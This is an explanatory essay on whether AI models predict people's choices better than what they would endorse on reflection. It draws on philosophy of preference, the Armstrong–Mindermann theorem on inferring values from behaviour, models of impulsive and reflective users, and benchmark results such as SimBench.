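# Do AI models predict what people will do better than what they would endorse?

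## What people do, what they say they want, and what they would endorse

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Because people wrote most of that text, it can also make predictions about people, such as how someone will answer a survey question, which product she will buy, or which of two jobs she will take. Predicting what a person will choose is different from predicting whether she would stand by that choice after thinking it over, and a model can be good at one without being good at the other. Whether today's models are better at predicting choices is an open question. It matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, because "what people want" could mean what they choose or what they would endorse on reflection.

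*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders groceries to match. In the example, the manufacturer gains nothing from selling extra food and wants owners to like the pantry in the long run, so that they buy another one or recommend it to friends. The pantry works well for most groceries. It never lets the milk run out, and the owner likes some of the unfamiliar foods it orders. But she knows she can't leave an open bag of Doritos alone, so she allows herself a few small bags and no large ones. The pantry has data on the bags she empties but not on this rule, so it replaces the small bags with large ones and then orders more of those. She ends up eating far more Doritos than she wants to. If researchers asked what she would pay for the pantry, she would say almost nothing.

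The forecast that she will finish whatever is in the kitchen comes true every time, and the restocking helps it come true. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives an earlier version of the example, in which a party host keeps refilling a bowl of chips because a guest keeps emptying it. The host assumes that the guest's behaviour shows what she wants, but she goes home wishing she had eaten less.

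A model inside the pantry could aim at any of four targets:

| Target | What it is | The pantry owner's case |
|---|---|---|
| Next choice | What she will do; the want that an observer infers from her choices is her *revealed preference* | She finishes the large bag |
| Stated preference | What she says she wants when asked, with no special reflection | "I'm trying to eat healthily" |
| Ideal preference | What she says she wishes she wanted or chose | She wishes she had no craving for Doritos |
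| Considered judgment | The view she holds after information, time and argument | A few small bags are about right |

The remarks in the middle rows are invented, but the small bags come from the original story, where the owner thinks that a life without Doritos would be no life at all. So her ideal preference and her considered judgment can differ too. *Endorsement* is a person's approval of a choice or outcome on reflection, as measured by a considered judgment. A *conflict item* is a case in which what a person chooses differs from what she would endorse. In this example, Doritos are a conflict item and milk is not.

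Ideal preferences are easy to collect. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, showed people news articles and asked them to rate, on a 100-point scale, how much they would "actually" want to read each one and how much they would "ideally" want to. Someone might ideally want even-handed political reporting but actually be drawn to clickbait. Asking about ideals is a real improvement on counting clicks, but a person can answer the "ideally" question in a second or two, and nothing in the wording makes her think harder about it than about the "actually" question.

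Self-control is only one source of conflict items. Kleinberg and colleagues also discuss software that reads x-rays, which developers usually train on radiologists' diagnoses because the patient's true condition is rarely known. A tired radiologist can give a diagnosis that her expertise doesn't support, and they cite research suggesting that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. A program that predicted her diagnoses perfectly would reproduce the errors she makes when tired. Temptation plays no part in these errors, and she would withdraw them if she looked again.

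### Philosophical accounts of the difference

Philosophers and economists made these distinctions long before AI models were trained on behaviour. In a 1971 essay on free will, Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires (to do something) from second-order desires (to have a certain desire). He gave special weight to second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one she acts on. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients, but does not want the craving to make him take drugs, has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

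Frankfurt's best-known case concerns two addicts. One wishes that the craving did not move him, and the other has never considered the matter. Both take the drug. For the purpose of predicting the next choice they are the same person, and a record of their drug-taking, however long, need not tell them apart. Yet only one of them is acting against a view he holds about himself. (Second-order desires are not automatically wise, of course. A person can wish she liked opera because her friends do.)

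The economist John Harsanyi drew a similar distinction for a different purpose. He held that social policy should satisfy people's preferences, but saw that it would be absurd to include preferences that rest on a mistake. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he therefore separated *manifest* preferences from *true* ones. Manifest preferences are those people show in their behaviour, and may reflect false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. True preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Under Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, a person's own wants are still the only final criterion of what is good for them, and calling a want irrational means claiming that it conflicts with their other, deeper wants.

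Harsanyi's later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* makes the idea more concrete. A man with pneumonia asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes that it works better than medicine A. His actual preference is for B and his informed preference is for A, though he shows no weakness of will. If a drug addict concludes after careful reflection that he should quit, that is his informed preference, even if he keeps giving in. Observers must equally accept his conclusion if he decides, after reflecting as carefully, that he would be better off continuing. Harsanyi counts verbal statements, along with choices, as evidence of *actual* preferences, so a survey answer alone does not establish an informed preference. He also says that informed preferences are theoretical constructs which nobody can observe directly.

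Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reconstructs how philosophers came to require full information, the most demanding standard, before counting what a person desires as good for them. My actual desires don't settle what is good for me, because I may desire a drug without knowing its long-term effects. A second proposal is that something is good for me if I would desire it with full information, which on some versions includes having experienced every life open to me. But this fully informed person may be nothing like me. If I am a labourer with no schooling, and he has learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems, his wish to spend the day on a proof is little guide to how I should spend mine. Peter Railton therefore proposed asking what he would want *me* to want in my actual situation.

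Connie Rosati and David Sobel objected that no such advisor could exist, because comparing two very different lives from the inside would require him to occupy points of view that exclude each other. Rosati also doubted that the actual person need care what the advisor thinks. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. The advisor needs empathy to grasp how the friends feel, but if the woman has none, his advice may not move her. Shemmer adds a case in which the advisor undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require. It might be quite unreasonable for the actual person to follow his advice.

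These objections apply most strongly to the idea of *full* information. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept a more modest account, in which a person knows everything she is capable of knowing. A considered judgment is an even more modest standard. It is what an actual person concludes after receiving information, time and argument, and researchers can at least try to collect it. Shemmer's convert is still a problem, though. If careful reflection could reasonably lead to more than one conclusion, then some questions have no single considered judgment to predict, and a failed prediction does not necessarily reflect a misunderstanding of the person.

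What a person would endorse also depends on when she judges it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when she judges it by the preferences she holds at the end. This definition allows for people changing their minds, but it also means that if an AI system changed her preferences along the way, she judges by the changed preferences.

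### Why a survey answer is not an endorsement

Researchers can't simply ask people what they want and treat the answer as what they endorse, as an audit of Facebook described by Kleinberg and colleagues shows. The News Feed algorithm ranks posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. The audit found that in the United States it ranked Black friends' posts lower in white users' feeds, and vice versa. In India it ranked Muslim friends' posts lower in Hindu users' feeds. But when the researchers asked users how much they wanted to see particular posts, the users valued both groups' posts equally.

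Kleinberg and colleagues take the equal ratings to be the users' deliberate preference and the clicks to be automatic behaviour. Two findings give this some support. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, where users choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version of the task. But the ratings could also be equal because few people will tell a researcher that they prefer posts from their own race. Both explanations could be partly right.

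Self-presentation of this kind does affect quick answers. *Rushing to Appear Virtuous* (Protzko et al., 2019) reports two experiments, each with 1,500 participants, in which Americans marked ten statements about themselves true or false, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone". The researchers counted how many of the ten answers were the flattering ones. Half the participants were told to answer each question in under eleven seconds, and half to take longer than that. The hurried group gave more flattering answers, averaging 5.07 against 4.72 in the first experiment and 4.89 against 4.61 in the second. The effects are small (about 0.14 and 0.11 of a standard deviation), and people who answered at their own pace scored about the same as the slow group, so haste is probably not distorting most ordinary surveys. The slow condition is also a poor model of reflection, because in the first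 experiment participants in it took only twelve seconds per question on average, and fewer than half followed the instruction.

The experiments show that people can give virtuous-sounding answers without deliberating. Haste made people's statements more respectable in these experiments, whereas in the Facebook evidence it made their choices more biased. If both findings hold generally, a model could become very good at predicting quick survey answers by learning what people like to be seen saying. Its predictions would often look like predictions of what people endorse, because the respectable answer and the considered one are frequently the same.

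### How a language model comes to predict people

A language model first learns to predict the next word of text that people wrote. Much of this text is about people, including novels, court reports, product reviews and advice columns, and predicting it well requires some grasp of how people act and talk. The text records what people regret as well as what they buy, so there is no obvious reason for this stage of training to make a model better at predicting what people choose than what they would endorse.

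In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to read pairs of life stories and choose which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories differed in such things as income, longevity and working conditions. The model's choices helped to predict the people's choices. The choices were hypothetical, however, so the finding concerns something closer to stated preference than to behaviour.

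Developers then train the model further, usually on human ratings of its replies. They often use the ratings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two replies a rater will prefer. Some researchers also train models directly on records of human choices. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, observe that developers usually collect ratings during a conversation or straight after it. At that point, a user who asked for advice does not yet know how it turned out. Their proposed system asks the user again after it detects a later event that may be related.

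*Mind the Gap* (2026) and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) investigate whether the models' *own* stated preferences match the choices they make, which is a different question.

### Two forms of the hypothesis

One form of the hypothesis is that, at a given time, models predict people's choices more accurately than what those people would endorse. The *prediction gap* is the accuracy on choices minus the accuracy on endorsement, with each scaled by how predictable that target is. Without this scaling, the gap could be misleading. If people repeat their own choices 95% of the time and their own considered judgments 80% of the time, a raw difference of fifteen points may come entirely from that difference in consistency.

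A model that predicts endorsement at least as well as choice would count against this form of the hypothesis, but the test has to include plenty of conflict items, where choice and endorsement differ. Suppose the two agree on 90 questions out of 100, and a model predicts every choice correctly and gives the same answers for endorsement. It gets endorsement wrong on all ten conflict items, yet its overall scores differ only slightly, at 100% for choices and 90% for endorsement. Good performance on opinion surveys would not refute the hypothesis either, because the surveys measure stated preference, the same problem that makes the Facebook ratings hard to interpret.

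The hypothesis could easily be false. Choices depend on hunger, mood, fatigue and what is on the shelf, and a model usually has no data on any of these. Considered judgments may be steadier. It could well be easier to predict what a rested radiologist would conclude from an x-ray than what a particular radiologist will write at the end of a long shift. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that more behavioural data will not by itself reveal what people want, and a related formal proof shows that the same behaviour is compatible with different values. But language models learn from more than behaviour, so neither argument shows that they must predict what people do better than what they would endorse.

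The other form of the hypothesis is that further training widens the gap. This could happen if, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues' observation suggests, ratings that people give on the spot train a model on their immediate reactions and provide little information about their later ones. Training could also have the opposite effect. Raters tend to approve of fair and cooperative replies, whereas people in real negotiations bluff and retaliate. Training on approval might therefore shift a model's predictions towards conduct that people endorse and away from what they do, which would shrink the gap or even reverse it.

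A gap between a model's accuracy on choices and its accuracy on endorsement could exist and still be shrinking. The gap could also widen while the model improves on both, if it improves faster on choices. Comparing an old model with a new one is weak evidence of whether the gap is widening, because the two will differ in size and data as well as in how their developers trained them on feedback. It would be better to test a single model before and after one stage of training, on the same conflict items. If its accuracy on endorsement kept up with its accuracy on choices, that would be evidence against the claim that this kind of training widens the gap, whatever gap the model had to begin with.

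## Why perfect prediction of behaviour does not reveal values

A model could predict every choice a person makes without showing what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer people's goals from their actions. These methods usually assume that people choose the best available action, or at least that they choose better actions more often than worse ones and otherwise err at random. But people's mistakes follow patterns, so Armstrong and Mindermann dropped these assumptions. They proved that an observer who assumes nothing about how rational someone is can infer nothing about her values from her actions.

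### The theorem

The proof uses three concepts. A *policy* gives the action a person takes in every possible situation. A *reward function* scores each action in each situation, from −1 to 1, by how much she values it. A *planner* is whatever turns her values into behaviour, including her reasoning, habits and blind spots. The planner p takes in the reward function R and returns the policy π, written p(R) = π.

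Suppose an observer knows an agent's whole policy and can therefore predict everything it does. The observer still cannot infer the agent's values from the policy alone. A planner is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, and the theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is some planner p for which p(R) = π. The planner that returns π for every reward function proves this. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any values if any planner is allowed.

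Take the owner of the smart pantry, and suppose that she snacks every night. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three planner-reward pairs that fit any policy, and in her case they come out like this:

| Account of the owner | Reward function | Planner | Tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loves snacks and chooses well | 1 for snacking, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest score | She snacks |
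| She hates snacks and always errs | −1 for snacking, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest score | She snacks |
| She is indifferent and follows a fixed habit | 0 for everything | Returns "snack" whatever the scores | She snacks |

Watching her for longer won't help, because the accounts all predict the same behaviour every night. Watching her in new surroundings resolves some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but not this one, because the policy already covers every situation she could be in. The more believable account, in which she likes a few crisps but can't stop once a bag is open, fits her behaviour equally well. The accounts differ only in what the pantry should do for her. It should restock if she loves snacks and clear the shelf if she hates them. If she eats them out of habit, neither choice matters to her.

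Regret is the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy actually followed. Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing result which shows that, whatever policy an AI system follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. For example, suppose the pantry doesn't know whether a large bag in the cupboard is worth 1 or −1 to its owner, and an empty cupboard is worth the opposite. A wrong decision then has a regret of 2. A pantry that always stocks the bag risks the full 2, while one that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1 in either case, which is the best guarantee it can offer.

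This worst-case bound applies only if the pantry can't rule out any reward function. The theorem makes no assumptions about planners, including the one most people would make, that people who hate snacks but mistakenly eat them every night are extremely rare.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

Preferring simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends, does not rule out the odd planners. Armstrong and Mindermann gave the observer this preference, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that the odd explanations are among the simplest. Any planner-reward pair that fits the owner contains enough information to regenerate her policy (just apply the planner to the reward function), so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The three pairs in the table are close to that minimum because each consists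 of the policy plus a brief instruction such as "ignore the scores". Whatever the sensible explanation of her behaviour is, reversing the sign of its reward function and reversing its planner to match gives an explanation of almost the same length in which she wants the opposite.

The sensible account is probably longer, because it has to state how far each bias moves her. In experiments on anchoring, people who had just considered an irrelevant number, the last digits of their social security number, were influenced by it when deciding how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that treats anchoring as a mistake has to include the size of the mistake in each case. It also needs a view of what rationality requires, which people disagree about. In one study, participants disagreed about which answer to the Allais paradox,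 a puzzle about choosing between gambles, was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann give examples to support the claim that the sensible account is longer, but it is a conjecture. They acknowledge that simplicity depends on the programming language, and that someone could contrive a language in which the sensible account is the shortest.

When scientists use Occam's razor to choose between two theories, they can usually test the simpler one against new observations. Here the competing accounts always predict the same observations, so new ones can't show which account is right. Preferring the simpler account may well help a developer find a good predictor of the owner's behaviour, but the simplest good predictor is not guaranteed to contain anything that corresponds to her values.

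The observer needs a *normative assumption*, which favours one account over another even though both predict the same behaviour. An example is "When people say they regret something, they usually mean it." The owner who groans at the empty bag could be a contented snack lover who enjoys complaining, but this assumption makes that unlikely.

People rely on such assumptions all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong's later post *Normative assumptions* returns to anchoring as an example. Almost everyone thinks that paying more after hearing a high random number is a mistake, and nobody suggests that people simply like paying prices close to random numbers. If the seller instead insults some customers and compliments others, and the flattered customers pay more, that looks less like a mistake. If the exchange is also televised, paying more after a compliment may be sensible. In each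 case an apparently irrelevant event changes what people will pay, and whether this counts as a bias depends on what we think people care about.

Evidence from inside the decision-maker might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet with a very strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he will. Either motive would lead her to call, so the call doesn't show which one she has. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show which, as long as the variable called "probability of winning" really represented her chance of winning as she estimated it.

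### Unlimited data and the problem of mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had argued informally for a similar conclusion in 2015. In his "easy goal inference problem", a researcher has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought even this version was far from solved, and real researchers would have much less data and computing power.

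Christiano thought the difficulty was in modelling human mistakes. A more accurate model of a human expert is always better for matching the expert, but to outperform the expert, a developer also has to know which parts of the expert's behaviour to discard, and this can't be determined from predictive accuracy. A perfect model of a tired radiologist would repeat her errors. In a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, it may be good enough to treat people as roughly rational with some random error. Christiano doubted that this would work for designing a city or running a company. He expected ordinary progress in AI to make behaviour fairly predictable, so he cared most about the problems that prediction would not solve.

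However, his table also includes the pantry owner's considered judgments. One possible sequence of observations is that someone gives her the facts about her diet, a quiet week and the best arguments on each side, and then asks what she thinks of the large bags. Her reply is in the table, so a perfect predictor of *all* her behaviour, including speech, would predict it. But the table doesn't show which reply should count if she would answer differently after hearing the arguments in a different order.

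For the prediction gap, the theorem and Christiano's argument show only that predicting choices well does not guarantee predicting endorsement well, and that someone has to specify the conditions of reflection before anyone can test a model on endorsement. A real model has nothing like Christiano's table. It may have learned from millions of everyday choices and very few judgments made after long reflection, and that imbalance alone could cause a gap.

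There may also be no well-defined set of values to find. Christiano suspected that cognitive scientists might eventually conclude that the question made no sense. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) develops this doubt, arguing that people construct many of their preferences as they go along and hold some values that they cannot measure on a common scale. If so, a single reward function would misdescribe their values even when paired with the right planner.

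### Users with an impulsive and a reflective side

The snack hater who errs every night is hard to believe in, but the 2022 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues shows the same ambiguity with believable people. It models someone scrolling through a feed who has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a reflective side, "system 2". Only the reflective side's gains and losses count towards her welfare.

After each item there is some chance, m, that the item hooks system 1, in which case she moves on to the next without deciding to. (The paper calls this quality "moreishness".) If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay. There is also a chance, q, after each item that system 2 still wants more. Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her. Items that she wants have an average value of v, and every item costs her W, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing. If she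 uses the platform at all, this gives:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

In both lines, the term containing q covers the items she wants and the term containing m covers the items she watches after she has had enough. If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 keeps her off the platform.

Two invented users, Ana and Ben, both have v = 4 and W = 1. Ana has q = 0.8 and m = 0.5, so on average she wants five items and then watches one more. Ben has q = 0.5 and m = 0.8, so on average he wants two items and then watches four more. Both watch six items on average, but Ana's net benefit is 5 × 3 − 1 = 14 and Ben's is 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. Swapping m and q leaves the entire distribution of session lengths unchanged, so a platform that recorded only how long people stayed could not tell which of the two benefited more, however much data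 it collected.

Suppose the platform now tries to serve Ben better by choosing content with a higher m to lengthen his sessions. By the time m reaches about 0.86, his average session has grown from six items to eight and his net benefit has fallen to zero. If m rises any further, he quits. The platform sees only that his engagement climbs steadily until he leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, sessions are always longest at the point where the user's net benefit is zero.

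The platform could use other behaviour to tell Ana and Ben apart. If the app inserts a break, system 2 gets a chance to take over, and Ben is much more likely than Ana to leave. He may also visit less often, or ask for the breaks himself. The platform could also survey a small sample of users. The problem is therefore less severe than in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but only because the model starts with the normative assumption that system 2's preferences are the real ones. This assumption is often plausible, but not always. In a later paper, *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues note that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when people have had plenty of practice in a predictable environment.

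*The Inversion Problem* extends the argument beyond social media by comparing behavioural data to sonar. A submarine's commander knows how long each sound takes to return, but to calculate a distance she also needs to know how fast sound travels through water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Recording more echoes can't replace that knowledge. Similarly, inferring preferences from clicks requires a theory of how preferences produce clicks. Psychology can't yet provide a precise enough theory, because it mostly gives the direction of an effect (people stereotype more when they act automatically) and the calculation also requires its size.

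Ordinary testing can also hide the failure, because developers check a model against more of the same behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a robot baseball umpire trained on human umpires' calls. The rulebook's strike zone is a rectangle, but the zone umpires actually call is an irregular oval, and the robot would learn the oval. It would look excellent when tested against more human calls. Checking its calls against the rulebook would expose the error, but the pantry owner has no rulebook to check against.

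Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, applies a similar argument to second-order desires. Someone scrolls past one video and watches another for twelve seconds. She may enjoy such videos and want more of them, or this one may have caught her eye even though she thinks they are a waste of time. She may have been watching in disgust, or not watching at all because her spouse had started talking to her. Brown also cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that someone who sees a smoker light up can't tell whether the smoker is savouring a reward or feeling ashamed of buying another pack. Brown concludes that recommender systems can't track people's second-order preferences while they rely mainly on signals like these.

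The conclusion is convincing for watch time, but an experiment that Brown cites suggests it would be too strong for behaviour in general. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their own screen time that they could not easily override. Without being paid to do so, 78% set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. Setting a limit is itself a choice, and it is hard to explain unless the person expects to spend more time on screens than she wants to, so some choices are good evidence of what people think about their other choices.

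### Inferring biases and preferences together

If choices contain such clues, an algorithm might infer a person's preferences and biases at the same time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes an algorithm that does this for simulated diners walking around a small grid of restaurants. The diners may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open. They may also discount the future inconsistently, like a person who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives. A *naive* diner doesn't foresee such reversals, so she heads for the vegetarian café by a route that passes the donut store, and goes into the donut store instead. A *sophisticated* diner foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it.

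The algorithm calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases are, given the route that the diner took. In the most telling example, a diner ends up at the donut store on two of three trips and takes the long way round to the café on the other. The algorithm gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, even though she visits the donut store more often, because the detour makes little sense for someone who is happy to eat donuts. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% judged that she preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this is compatible with an even split, but about half of them still rejected the conclusion that a simple count of visits would give.

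The method avoids the theorem's conclusion because its designers limited which planners it considers. Their diners can be ignorant, inconsistent or a little random, but none systematically seeks out what she hates. The designers also treat the diner's undiscounted preferences as her real ones. These are reasonable normative assumptions, and people's judgments about the diners broadly support them. But the diners are imaginary and cannot be asked what they value, so the experiment measures agreement with onlookers. Real people might not endorse the preferences that onlookers attribute to them.

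*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether an algorithm can learn biases from data, without anyone listing them in advance, by training a neural network to imitate the planners of simulated agents. The method still needed some assumptions. One version was given the agent's goals for some tasks, and another assumed that the agent was close to optimal. Learning the planner sometimes gave better estimates of the agent's goals than assuming the wrong bias did. But the neural network was a much less exact planner than a conventional algorithm, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit. Better networks could reduce these errors, but the method would still need the starting assumptions.

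A bias can even help an observer who understands it work out what a person values. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person deciding whether to approach one of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one she prefers. An overoptimistic person heads for the one she wants more. But an observer who mistook her for a rational agent would misjudge how much she minds falling in.

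*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences and decision errors together from choices made by language models. This predicted new choices better than estimating preferences alone. Separating preferences from errors can therefore improve prediction, which gives developers a practical reason to attempt it even when prediction is their only goal. But better predictions don't show that the method separates preferences from errors the way the chooser would.

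### What changes when a model reads what people write

A recommender system may have little data besides clicks, but a language model has also learned from what people write about their regrets, so it is not like an observer who has only a record of choices. Someone who knew only the pantry owner's snacking record would have no reason to prefer one account of her over another, but if they had also read a few thousand complaints about open bags of crisps, they would have a fairly good idea of which account was right.

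This does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann. Writing is an action too, so a complete policy includes everything the owner says, and an odd enough planner can explain her remarks as easily as her snacking. But their result concerns what an observer can deduce without normative assumptions, and people often apply their own assumptions when they write. They call one thing a lapse and another a matter of taste, or tell a friend that he'll be sorry. A model that learns to predict such text has to learn, at least roughly, how people make these distinctions, but it doesn't have to prove that they are right. To predict what the owner would endorse, it is enough to know how she would judge the matter, which is a fact about her that can be inferred from evidence.

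Researchers have begun to combine this kind of knowledge with inference from actions. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to help interpret an imaginary diner's movements, then weighs the possible explanations statistically. The system could use her actions when the Japanese restaurant was closed to infer that she liked Japanese food. This case is much easier than the pantry owner's because there is no conflict between what the diner does and what she would endorse.

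Relying on what people say also has problems. *Normative assumptions* considers asking people about their values and training a system to discount lies and biased answers. The system would need examples of both, which people would also have to label. If different people do the labelling, one group's biases determine which of another group's statements are believed. The post concludes that a definition of human values built this way would not be useless, but would probably fail hideously in some unusual cases.

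Even sincere people may give unreliable accounts of their own preferences. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, in *Human bias in algorithm design*, agree that behaviour is a misleading guide to what people would rationally prefer, but warn against replacing it entirely with what people say. Decades of research suggest that people often can't explain their preferences. They know that the nachos look better than the salad without knowing why, and any reason they give may be a guess. A language model trained on such explanations will learn the guesses along with the insights. Advice and confessions also describe people in general, and may be little help in judging whether this particular owner is troubled by her snacking.

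Morewedge and colleagues suggest comparing stated and revealed preferences, which can show where people's choices are likely to depart from what they would rationally prefer. Netflix users, for example, tend to put highbrow films on their watch lists and then stream lowbrow ones. That pattern is a good reason to suspect a conflict between what people watch and what they would endorse, but it doesn't show which choice a particular viewer would endorse. She might wish she had watched the documentary, or she might decide, on reflection, that a comedy was right after a long day and that she had only added the documentary because it seemed like the kind of film she ought to want.

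## Benchmarks that compare predicted opinions with predicted choices

Several benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) measure how well models predict both what people say and what they choose. The headline results suggest that choices are harder to predict, although some of these results depend heavily on how the researchers calculated the scores. This is the opposite of what we would expect under a simple version of the hypothesis, in which models have learned how people behave but not what they think.

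### Opinions, gambles and moral dilemmas in SimBench

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these benchmarks. It combines 20 existing datasets, with participants from more than 130 countries. The questions cover political opinions, personality, general knowledge, gambles and moral dilemmas. The model reads a description of a group, such as Americans who do paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and estimates what percentage of the group would pick each option.

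The score starts from the total variation distance between the predicted percentages and the real ones. To calculate it, take the difference for each option, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total. The result is the share of people whom the model assigned to the wrong option. SimBench then compares this with the distance for an uninformed guess that splits the group evenly between the options:

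score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / even split's distance)

Suppose that 80% of a group would divert a runaway train and 20% would not. The even split is wrong by 30 percentage points. A model that predicts 70% is wrong by 10 points, so it scores 67, and one that predicts 40% is wrong by 40 points and scores −33. A perfect prediction scores 100. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the even split's average distance across the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when a group really does split evenly.)

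They tested 45 models, none trained specially for the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 34.55, and DeepSeek-R1, the best model with downloadable weights, scored 34.52. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than the even split. The table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on each dataset, grouped by what people had to do.

| What people had to do | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores |
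|---|---|
| Give opinions or report beliefs | OpinionQA (United States) 67.2; Afrobarometer 47.8; European Social Survey 44.5; GlobalOpinionQA 44.1; International Social Survey Programme 42.2; attitudes to science 33.2; conspiracy beliefs 30.1; Latinobarómetro 19.6 |
| Describe their own personality or outlook | "Big Five" personality traits 51.2; authoritarianism 27.0; Machiavellianism −9.2 |
| Judge something put in front of them | Safety of chatbot replies 78.0; whether one sentence follows from another 45.8; number patterns 19.4; jokes 19.2 below zero |
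| Answer factual questions | Wisdom of Crowds 56.8; general knowledge 53.0 |
| Choose an action in a described situation | Classic moral dilemmas 70.7; gambles 5.5; Moral Machine dilemmas −38.2 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models are better at predicting stated opinions than behavioural choices. The five best configurations scored between 59 and 67 on OpinionQA but between −18 and 16 on the gambles. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, all five did worse than predicting an even split would. These results are evidence against the simple hypothesis that models predict what people will do better than what they would endorse.

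SimBench is weaker evidence than its scores suggest, because only three of its 20 datasets ask people to choose an action. On one of them, the classic dilemmas, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than on any opinion survey, but that dataset has only 15 questions. The evidence for a difference therefore comes mainly from the gambles and the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. SimBench counts the Moral Machine answers as decisions, but they could just as reasonably count as opinions, because people are saying what a car should do, and few of them will ever face anything like the situation. In that case, the models' worst result would be a failure to predict what people think is right.

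The low scores on gambles, by contrast, result partly from the formula. If 55% of people prefer one gamble, an even split is off by only 5 points, so a model that predicts 62% is off by 7 points and scores −40. The same 7-point error on a question where 90% of people agree would score about 83. Hu and colleagues also analysed the raw distances, adjusting for which model made the prediction and for how divided people were. On that measure, the models' errors on gambles were almost 10 percentage points smaller than their errors on Afrobarometer, a survey of African public opinion. The models' predictions about gambles may therefore be fairly close to people's actual choices and still not improve on an even split.

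Models' scores also vary widely across the opinion surveys. OpinionQA and Latinobarómetro, which surveys Latin America, are almost 48 points apart, so knowing that a question asks for an opinion doesn't help much in predicting how well a model will do on it.

These surveys measure stated preferences, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can predict what people would endorse. The models did well on the questions that people answer most readily in public and badly on some about less respectable traits, such as Machiavellianism. We would expect this pattern if the models had mostly learned which answers sound respectable.

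### Effects of reasoning and training

Letting models reason before they answered made little difference overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46, and OpenAI o4-mini's rose from 27.77 to 28.99 when it reasoned for longer. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the predictions too rational, whereas people often rely on rules of thumb. The scores for individual datasets fit this explanation poorly. With reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 5.5 to 15.8 on gambles, where too much rationality should do the most harm, and fell from −38.2 to −56.7 on the Moral Machine dilemmas.

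SimBench also offers some evidence on whether further training widens the prediction gap. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered them on questions where people were most divided. They argue that a model first learns to give some probability to everything people might say, and tuning then rewards it for settling on the single best reply, which is a poor summary of people's answers when they are divided.

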